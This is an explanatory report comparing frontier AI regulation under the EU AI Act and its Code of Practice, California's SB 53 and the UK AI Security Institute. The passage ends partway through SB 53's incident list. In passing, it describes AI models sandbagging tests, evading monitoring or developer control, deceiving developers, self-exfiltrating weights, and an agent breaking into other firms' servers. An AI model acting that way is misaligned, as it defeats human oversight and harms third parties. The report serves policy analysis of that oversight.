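# Frontier AI regulation compared: the European Union's duties and evaluations, California's SB 53 and the United Kingdom's voluntary testing

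## What the three regimes are and what they try to constrain

Frontier AI regulation consists of laws and government programs aimed at the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union, California and the United Kingdom each have such a regime. The EU's AI Act places legal duties on the companies and requires them to test their models. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires companies to publish their safety plans and report the most serious failures. In the United Kingdom, a government institute tests models before release if their developers agree to provide them.

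### From training run to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so the models that qualify keep changing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) listed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3 among its examples for March 2025, and newer models have since overtaken all three. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many tasks it wasn't specifically built for, such as writing code, translating a contract and answering a chemistry question. American texts often call general-purpose models "foundation models".

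A developer makes such a model in stages, starting with small experimental runs. It then pre-trains a neural network on an enormous amount of text and other data, a process that adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, refuse some requests and carry out long tasks. Around this time the developer's staff test the model and often start using it in their own work, which is known as internal deployment. Some developers also give access to an early version to an external evaluator, a person or body outside the company that tests the model or checks the company's claims. Finally, the developer releases the model, either by selling access over the internet while keeping the weights on its own servers, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download, which it cannot undo.

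The EU and California rules refer to different points in a model's development. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) start a model's lifecycle at the large pre-training run and count everything its maker does to it afterwards as part of the same lifecycle. SB 53's most visible duty, a report on each new model, is tied to deployment. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines deployment as making the model available to a third party, unless the access is mainly for development or evaluation. A company may therefore use a model for real work internally for months before the report is due.

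Both laws also need a way to pick out the models they cover, and both use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP belongs to its top class, the "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". SB 53 draws its line at 10^26, ten times higher. A common rule of thumb gives a sense of these numbers. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (in effect, each weight) and each token, a token being a word or a piece of one:

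C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 8.3 trillion tokens of training data comes to 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8.3 × 10^12), which lands almost exactly on the European line. Later work on the model counts as well. SB 53 adds in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the EU AI Act's *Recital 111* adds the compute spent on generating synthetic training data.

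Compute is a practical basis for a legal threshold because companies can estimate it in advance, though nobody involved thinks that compute and danger are the same thing. A company must reserve its chips before training starts, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use. The European Commission therefore expects the company to notify it before training is complete if the company can foresee that the model will cross the threshold. According to the same recital, people may understand the full range of a model's abilities only after it reaches the market. If the threshold depended on those abilities, a company might not know in advance whether the law applied to it.

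Compute is also a flawed measure. Better algorithms achieve the same ability with less compute, so any fixed threshold becomes outdated, and a small specialized model might be dangerous yet fall below every threshold. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". The EU lets the Commission adjust its threshold and designate individual models below it. California's process is slower. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year, and the legislature decides whether to act on them. Heavy compute alone also does not bring a model under the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission would not count a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech.

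### Where the regimes came from

The European rules for frontier models were a late addition to the AI Act. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021 as a law about uses of AI, with the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring or medical devices. The first draft did not include general-purpose models. They were added as generative AI spread rapidly, according to the legal introduction *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026, says the EU "scrambled" in 2023 to fit them in.

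The resulting chapter has applied since 2 August 2025. For the top class of models, the EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires evaluation, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), along with risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity. The power to enforce these duties took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the makers of these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A package of amendments delayed the high-risk rules, the original core of the Act, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models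 under the microscope* (2026).

California's law was a second attempt. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required companies to run safety tests on models that cost more than $100 million to train (Brice, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, 2024). Companies would also have had to be able to turn off the models they directly controlled (*Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, Los Angeles Times, 2024), a provision soon known as the kill switch. The bill would also have placed duties on firms that supply computing power and created a state Board of Frontier Models.

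Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialized models might prove as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a model was used, so a harmless use of a large system would face the same strict standards as a risky one, and that it was not based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. Newsom accepted that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and asked a group of academics for a better approach.

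That group produced the California report of June 2025. Bommasani and colleagues endorsed no particular bill but argued for a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would disclose more about their safety practices, whistleblowers would be protected, outside evaluators would be free to do their work, and governments would collect reports of harm. Three weeks later, Senator Scott Wiener used those recommendations to rewrite SB 53, which had been a smaller bill on whistleblowers and public computing. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he presented the new duties as a way to turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, a year to the day after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above the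 compute threshold.

SB 53, the law Newsom signed, has almost the same scope that he objected to in his veto message. Its coverage still depends on compute and money, and it still leaves out small specialized models. It drops the vetoed bill's mandatory safety tests, kill switch and new state board, which suggests that the burden on developers mattered more than the scope.

The British regime began with a summit in November 2023, when the UK government brought governments and AI companies together at Bletchley Park to discuss the risks of frontier AI. The countries present agreed a declaration, described in a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament as "an initial, mutual understanding of frontier AI", but it bound nobody to anything specific. On 2 November the government launched the AI Safety Institute, which made an existing taskforce permanent, according to the UK government's *Prime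 Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Early in 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute tests models before and after release, and the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the developers whose models it has evaluated.

The founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave two reasons for having a public body test advanced models. Most testing took place inside the companies that made the models, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also require secret knowledge, for instance about weapons, that only governments hold. The paper said that the institute "is not a regulator", does not certify any system as safe, and is not responsible for the decision to release one.

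### Developer conduct and model behavior

Every rule in this field binds a company or a person, because a court cannot fine a model, but the rules differ in how compliance is determined. Some govern developer conduct, such as whether the company wrote a plan, guarded its model's weights, or filed a report on time. Others concern model behavior, and checking compliance with them requires examining the model, for example to see whether it will help a user make a nerve agent or tries to evade the software that monitors it.

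A duty to test a model does not fit neatly on either side of this line. Running the test is conduct, and a company meets a bare duty to test by running it, whatever the score. The score matters in law only if another rule requires the company to act on it, such as by fixing the weakness or withholding the model. Article 55 of the AI Act connects testing to action by requiring evaluation "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks".

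SB 53 constrains models less directly. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework explaining how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks. The framework must describe the thresholds at which a model's abilities would become dangerous and the safeguards the company applies in response. If the company promises in the framework to withhold any model that crosses a threshold, that promise becomes legally binding, but the company chooses the threshold. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the approach as "governance by transparency rather than direct constraint of model capabilities", which is a fair summary, although the company's own promises do bind it.

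A company can follow its safety plan fully and still release a model that behaves badly. Suppose a developer's framework says that before each release the company will give the model fifty hacking exercises, each limited to one hour, and will add safeguards if it solves more than thirty. The new model solves twenty, so the company publishes the result, completes its paperwork and releases the model on schedule. A month later, some customers run the model as an agent, with software tools and several days to finish a job, far longer than any of the exercises, and it breaks into other firms' servers to get the data it needs.

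This company appears to have done what SB 53 asks. It might have no incident to report, because three of the statute's four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the fourth involves a model deceiving its own developer. Under the AI Act, the AI Office could ask whether one-hour exercises reflected the state of the art, and could require the company to reduce the risk. If the company had given AISI access in time, AISI might have caught the problem with a longer test, but the company would still have decided whether to release the model. Conversely, a developer that skips its promised tests breaks its plan even if the model it releases harms nobody.

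Rules about a company's conduct matter even though it is the model that breaks into the servers, because a rule about the model's behavior is only as good as the test behind it. Bommasani and colleagues point to the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation. The UK government acknowledged when it founded the institute that evaluations may fail to find the limits of a model's abilities or to show that its safeguards work. Models are also replaced within months, but a company's security and its habits of investigation carry over to the next model, including one with abilities that nobody has yet learned to test.

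### Four questions for judging a regime

The three regimes differ in which companies, models, stages of development and kinds of harm they cover. CSIS finds that the EU covers more models and a wider set of harms than any current US state law. SB 53 covers only catastrophes, meaning single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. The UK's AISI can examine any model already on sale or free to download, but it needs the developer's consent to examine an unreleased one.

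The two laws differ in what they disclose and to whom. SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety frameworks online, but it exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. Much of the information required by the AI Act goes to the AI Office under confidentiality rules. A regulator can therefore learn a great deal that the public never sees, and a company can publish a polished summary that no official has examined.

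A developer may check its own work, or a government or an external evaluator may check it. This choice has been among the hardest to settle in drafting. According to CSIS, lawmakers added a requirement to hire an outside evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final text, under which companies only have to disclose the extent to which they used one.

If a test shows that a model is dangerous, the consequence could be anything from a private warning to an order to take the model off the market. A fine for failing to publish a framework is different, because it punishes the developer's conduct, and a company can avoid it by publishing. The power to impose that fine does not let anyone stop a dangerous model whose developer has filed every document on time.

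## The European Union: duties on the developer combined with required model evaluation

The European Commission can tell a company to restrict a dangerous model or take it off the market, even if the company has filed every document on time. This power follows a series of duties on the company that begin before the model has finished training. The AI Act sets out these duties in a few paragraphs of general language, and a separate Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns them into steps a company can follow.

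### Which models fall in the top class

Under the Act, a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market is the model's "provider". A provider has some duties for any general-purpose model. The Commission roughly counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Heavier duties apply only to general-purpose models with systemic risk.

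A systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Spam would not qualify, because any small model can write it. The risk must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, for example by endangering public health or security.

A model belongs in the top class if tests and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities (European Commission, *Article 51*, official text as amended to July 2026). A model above the compute threshold is presumed to have them. The Commission can also designate a model, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the Scientific Panel. The panel, an advisory body of 60 independent AI experts, had recently held its first meeting when the Commission's enforcement powers began (European Commission, *Commission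 starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the model stays in the class if the Commission finds the argument weak. A provider whose model the Commission has designated by decision can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and with new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the class, leaving out trade secrets.

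### What the Act requires

Every provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties under the European Commission's *Article 53*. It must keep technical documentation, including its test results, ready for the AI Office. It must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Providers that release a model and its weights under a free and open-source license are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

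For the top class, Article 55 adds duties of evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the article in full. Evaluations must use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The risk assessment must cover the model's development as well as its release and use. Incident reports must reach the AI Office without undue delay and include possible corrective measures. The cybersecurity duty extends to the model's physical infrastructure.

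The Act's duties do not specify how many tests are enough or how much risk is too much. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, called the Act "relatively vague" on how companies should carry out these duties. A provider may rely on a code of practice to show compliance until a European technical standard exists. A provider that uses neither must satisfy the Commission that it has complied by other adequate means.

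### One model's path through the Code

The Code of Practice has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last is specific to models with systemic risk. Independent experts led the drafting over nine months. Their chairs were the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake and the researcher Matthias Samwald, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). The safety chapter's full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is long and full of cross-references, so it helps to follow one imaginary model through it.

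If a company learns on 1 March 2027 that a model it is training will pass 10^25 FLOP, it has until 15 March to notify the Commission. If it notifies on 15 March, it has until 12 April to approve a Safety and Security Framework, its company-wide plan for assessing and limiting systemic risks. It then has five business days from approval to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

The Framework must state when during development the company will run quick tests, how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and what safeguards it will need as the risk grows. It must also assign responsibility within the company and estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far.

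During training, the company runs the quick tests. Before release, it must complete a full assessment, which starts with a list of risks. Four are compulsory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of human control over the model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The company must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to fundamental rights or public health. It then writes scenarios for each risk it identifies. One might describe a criminal gang with no skilled hacker using the model to shut down a hospital's network.

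The company then analyzes each risk. It collects outside information, such as records of past incidents and expert opinions, and tests the model. It works out how each scenario could unfold and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate may be a number or a word such as "moderate".

The chapter's strictest requirements are about testing. Testers must try to bring out the model's full ability, using at least as much skill as the people who might misuse it and the tools that customers are likely to connect to it. A developer that tested its model only in one-hour hacking exercises would probably fall short if it knew that customers would run the model as an agent for days. Testers must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. They need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough computing power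 and time. For most risks, the chapter considers at least 20 business days appropriate.

The company now compares the results with risk tiers that it has written itself. For cyberattacks, it might have written one tier for a model that can exploit known flaws in outdated software, and a higher one for a model that can break into a well-defended network without help. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The company also adds a safety margin in case its tests have understated the danger or its safeguards fail.

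The company, not a public authority, sets these thresholds. The Code does not specify a test score or a probability of catastrophe that would disqualify a model. The company must justify its choices to the AI Office, which can challenge the reasoning.

If the company finds the risk acceptable by its own criteria, it may proceed. Otherwise, it must hold the model back or restrict it as necessary, improve its safeguards and repeat the assessment. It might filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor what users ask for, or limit access to approved customers. These safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them.

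The company must also protect the model's weights against theft, including by a team roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It must also plan for insiders, and the chapter counts AI models that might copy themselves out of the company's systems as insiders. The security rules do not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

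If the release date is 1 September 2027, the company must give the AI Office a Model Report by then. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would invalidate that judgment. It includes the test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can examine more than the scores. It also describes how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, by 22 September, provided it submits a shorter interim version without delay.

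The AI Office therefore has no guaranteed time to read the report before the public can use the model. The company needs no license or approval. European regulation of frontier models resembles an audit more than drug approval, where the regulator must agree before the first sale.

The company's duties continue after release. It must update the Model Report if something substantially weakens its case for the model's safety, such as a serious incident, a near miss or a new tool that makes the model more capable. If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, except for models that have not changed or that a stronger model will replace within a month. It must also review the Framework, and any failures to follow it, at least once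 a year.

### When an outsider must test the model

Under the chapter, both the company's own team and an independent external evaluator must test the model. "Independent" means the evaluator doesn't depend on the company financially or for its management or operations, and is free to reach its own conclusions. The company must give the evaluator adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyze the evaluator's test runs without permission.

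A provider may do without an external evaluator in two cases. One is that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already been through the process or that was on the market before the Code. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from small differences that don't materially raise the risk, and the provider must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. This exception suits a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model and should rarely cover one that sets new benchmark records.

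The provider may also proceed if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. It must have started looking early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days. It must also treat the lack of an outside test as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is the more troubling of the two, because evaluators may be scarcest for the newest dangers. A provider that uses either exception must explain in its Model Report why it qualified.

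After release, the company must also give an adequate number of external testers free access to the model's most capable released version, to a version with minimal safeguards, and to any written reasoning the model produces. It may not retaliate against testers who follow basic rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The "similarly safe or safer" exception also applies here.

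### Deadlines for reporting serious incidents

The 2024 text of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches and sets a deadline for each class of incident, counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved.

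| Result of the incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or self-exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

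A company must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that its model led to the harm, even indirectly. If a customer's agent broke into other firms' servers, the model's provider would probably have five days to report it. The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it.

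Developers have longer to report a death than a disrupted power grid. The difference seems to reflect how quickly the damage could spread, since an official who hears about a failing grid within two days may still be able to limit the consequences.

### Duties on the company and rules about the model

Most of the chapter regulates what the company does. An official could check, without examining the model, whether the provider notified the Commission, approved a Framework, appointed a senior person to oversee risk and reported an incident on time. An official could check much of the security chapter the same way, including background checks on staff and a register of every copy of the weights.

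Other duties depend on the model. Officials need the test records, and perhaps a test of their own, to tell whether an evaluation brought out the model's full hacking ability, because the company's procedures don't show this. They also have to examine the model to see whether a determined user can defeat its safeguards. The chapter covers a model's propensities (what it tends to do) as well as its capabilities, so a tendency to deceive people or to resist changes to its goals can count against a model even if nobody has tried to misuse it.

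Both kinds of rule apply to the release decision. A provider may not release a model with unacceptable risks, so the Code does limit which models can be released. But each provider defines "unacceptable" itself, so two providers could test equally dangerous models, apply different thresholds and reach opposite decisions while both following the Code. The AI Office would then have to show that one provider's justification was inadequate.

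### Who signed, and what they gained

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small European firms whose models are far less capable than frontier models.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The company said it was signing because it "supports AI safety", The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* reports. It must show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The refusal did not exempt Meta from the Act, because the duties in Articles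 53 and 55 apply to the providers they cover whether or not those providers sign the Code.

Signing the Code mainly changes how the European Commission checks a company. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the Code. A company that doesn't sign must explain how its own measures satisfy the law, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point. It may also receive more demands for information and for access to its models. The AI Office also said it would treat signatories that had not implemented everything immediately after signing as acting in good faith. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

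Signing the Code makes it easier for a company to show the Commission that it complies with the law, but the Commission can still disagree. Article 55 reserves the "presumption of conformity", under which regulators assume that a company is obeying the law, for companies that comply with European harmonised standards. According to the Code's own statement of objectives, in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". CSET and AI Frontiers therefore overstated the benefit of signing when they described it as a presumption of conformity.

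### What the Commission can do

The request for information, described in the European Commission's *Article 91*, is the mildest of the powers the Commission gained in August 2026. The Commission can demand the documents the Act requires a provider to keep, and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The Scientific Panel can also prompt a request if it needs the information for its own work. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for misleading answers.

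Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, the AI Office can also test a model if a company's documents aren't enough to determine whether it has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It can then run the tests itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure, can give these testers access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. This can include every level of access that the company's employees have. The Commission may also require the company to switch off logging during the tests. Otherwise, the company could record the testers' questions and train its next model on them.

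Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk if a test gives rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The Commission can also require the provider to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The article uses the word "request", but a provider that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The article lets the Commission demand compliance with Articles 53 and 54 but oddly omits Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. The specific power to order safeguards depends on an evaluation under Article 92. The AI Office may therefore have to test a dangerous model before it can order the company to fix it, which would make its technical ability as important as its legal powers. The power to restrict or recall a model doesn't depend on an evaluation, and the measure need only be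 "necessary and appropriate".

The procedural regulation also lets the Commission impose interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, if it sees an apparent breach of the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, publicly raised the possibility of a recall in September 2026 but limited it to "extreme cases".

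In normal circumstances, the European Commission treats "technical compliance dialogues" between its AI Office and providers as "a first tool of choice", and presents its formal powers as something to use when those talks are not enough. The talks began in 2025, a year before the Commission had enforcement powers, and the Commission said it would continue and, if anything, intensify them. During the talks, officials check how a company assesses its risks, answer its questions and press for better practice. The Act also provides for a "structured dialogue" before the Commission demands information, access or changes to a model. If a company offers to reduce a systemic risk during a structured dialogue held before a possible order under Article 93, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.

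There are good reasons for this preference. Nobody has much experience judging whether a frontier model is safe enough, and engineers will probably explain a weak test more candidly in a meeting than in a letter drafted by lawyers. A company can also fix a fault in days, while formal proceedings give it at least 21 days just to answer the preliminary findings. The drawback is that outsiders can't tell whether the AI Office persuaded a company to change its practice or gave up.

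### The case for combining the two

The people who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter called it "the best framework of its kind in the world". They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the case for it is strong, starting with the gaps in what companies were doing voluntarily. CSET noted in 2025 that developers had almost never defined the level of risk they would accept, which left them free to decide just before a release, when commercial pressure is strongest. Another review, cited by CSET, found that fewer than half of the companies examined reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks.

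Companies also chose which risks their frameworks covered. Henry Papadatos, who had given feedback on drafts of the Code, wrote in AI Frontiers in July 2025 that no company's framework fully addressed all four compulsory risks. Anthropic's omitted manipulation, and Meta's omitted loss of control. Under the Code, a company can still conclude that a risk is small, but it has to investigate first and show a regulator how it reached that conclusion.

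Combining duties on the company with tests of the model also ensures that test results have consequences, which a duty to test alone would not. The Code requires the company to write down in advance which results would be alarming, run a serious test, and act on what it finds. At the time, CSET judged these measures "significantly more rigorous and comprehensive than current best practices".

The requirement for external evaluators addresses what Papadatos described as the old complaint about companies "grading their own homework". The benefits may also reach people outside Europe. CSET argued that a company is unlikely to build a separate frontier model for the EU because training one costs so much. Tests done to meet EU rules would therefore cover the same model that the company sells in the United States.

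The drafters didn't think the Code would be enough by itself. They urged the Commission to update the Code regularly, hire many more technical experts and create a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The AI Office had launched a whistleblower tool by August 2026.

### Objections and replies

Industry complains most often about cost. A provider needs specialist testers, weeks of work, large amounts of computing power, outside evaluators and a new report every six months. Papadatos noted that 46 technology chief executives had asked for a two-year pause in the duties on general-purpose models. Defenders of the duties can reply that these costs are small compared with the cost of training such a model, and that the rules on similarly safe models spare companies from repeating the most expensive work. Smaller firms can also submit less detailed reports.

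That reply works for the largest developers but is weaker for companies that trail them. The drafters wrote the chapter for roughly 5 to 15 providers, and warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold or give companies a quick way to contest their classification. As of July 2026, the threshold in the official text had not changed. If it stays there, rules designed for a few rich companies will cover many firms well behind the frontier, and the complaint about cost will become much more convincing.

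Meta gave legal uncertainty as its reason for not signing the Code. The chapter relies heavily on words such as "appropriate", "adequate" and "state of the art", and the standard for a good test rises as the science improves. Supporters see this as a strength, since a fixed list of tests from July 2025 would already be obsolete. The Code gives companies far more guidance than Article 55 alone, so refusing to sign doesn't make the law any clearer for Meta. But the objection has merit, because a signatory can follow the Code and still be found in breach. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers are also disputing how far the Act itself reaches.

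Critics also fear that Europeans will get new models late, because a company that hasn't finished its European assessment could release the model elsewhere first. The Code's timetable makes this less of a problem. Companies don't have to wait for approval, can start looking for evaluators during training, and can submit the full Model Report up to three weeks after release. A well-organized company should be able to do most of the work alongside its normal preparations. The delay becomes substantial when a test finds a serious danger, but the rule is meant to hold a model back in that case. The Commission could also use interim measures to block a release at short notice, which is harder for companies to predict.

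Other critics object that the Code leaves too much to companies. A provider writes its own thresholds, chooses the outside evaluator, estimates the risk and decides whether to release. Defenders answer that it must at least commit itself beforehand. It may later revise its Framework, including the thresholds, as long as the new version remains state of the art, but it must record how and why it did so and send the new version to the AI Office. CSET therefore overstated the constraint when it argued that the predefined criteria stop providers from adjusting their tolerance when a release approaches.

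Papadatos accepted that thresholds set by regulators would be more consistent, and pointed to aviation, where the US authorities allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Regulators could set that number because they had long experience of how aircraft fail. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for a model that might help someone make a pathogen, so a government that set one today would largely be guessing. This is a fair reason to let companies write the first thresholds, but not to leave the thresholds with them indefinitely, especially once the AI Office has read a few dozen Model Reports and can see which companies accept risks that their competitors refuse.

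The public will find that comparison much harder. Papadatos wrote that companies must publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports, but the Code requires this only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and lets companies remove sensitive commercial information. CSET criticized this limited disclosure for weakening outside scrutiny. Since the company judges its own risks and the public sees little of the evidence, the European system relies heavily on officials being able and willing to challenge what they read.

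## California: published safety frameworks and incident reports

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its safety framework on its website, along with a summary of its risk assessments for each new model. The law doesn't require any state official to read either document. In the European Union, a provider sends its Framework and Model Report to officials, mostly in confidence.

### Who must publish, and what

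The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started training one and intends to use that much. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in gross revenue, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. A startup with $200 million in revenue that trains a model above the compute threshold must publish a short report at each release, report critical safety incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't need a safety framework. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so it's unclear what the state could do to a startup that ignored these duties.

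In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, reported that outside analysts put only a few models above the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. It expected other major labs to follow soon. The latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below the threshold, although a US government testing center had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law.

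A large developer's framework must address ten topics. The first four are the standards the company draws on, the capability thresholds that would signal a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies in response, and its review of those safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. The other six are outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, the response to incidents, internal governance, updates to the framework, and the risks of using the company's models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

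The list is less demanding than it looks, because the framework only has to describe how the company "approaches" each topic. A company that uses no outside assessors could apparently say so and comply. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the bill similarly, as a duty to explain "whether and how" developers manage catastrophic risks.

The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. On a literal reading, a company could loosen a threshold on 1 May, release a model under the looser threshold on 10 May, and publish and justify the change on 30 May. It would still have to publish a transparency report on the day of release, which would make the change harder to hide.

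In this transparency report, a smaller frontier developer need only give the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, any restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part and any other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in a system card, the document that many developers already publish with a new model. The company may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but it must describe the kind of material removed and the reason, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

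The public doesn't see developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A large developer sends summaries of these assessments to Cal OES, the governor's emergency services office, every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that the company chooses. Cal OES must restrict the summaries to staff who need to know. Because the duty applies to "any assessment" of this risk, a company that does few assessments would not have much to report.

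### What counts as a critical safety incident

The incident rules depend on the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The harm must exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage and come from a single incident involving a frontier model. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. Three of the European Code's four compulsory risks have a rough counterpart here, but the fourth, large-scale manipulation, does not. The law excludes information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity by the federal government, and falls in the value of a company's shares.

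A critical safety incident is any of these:

1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
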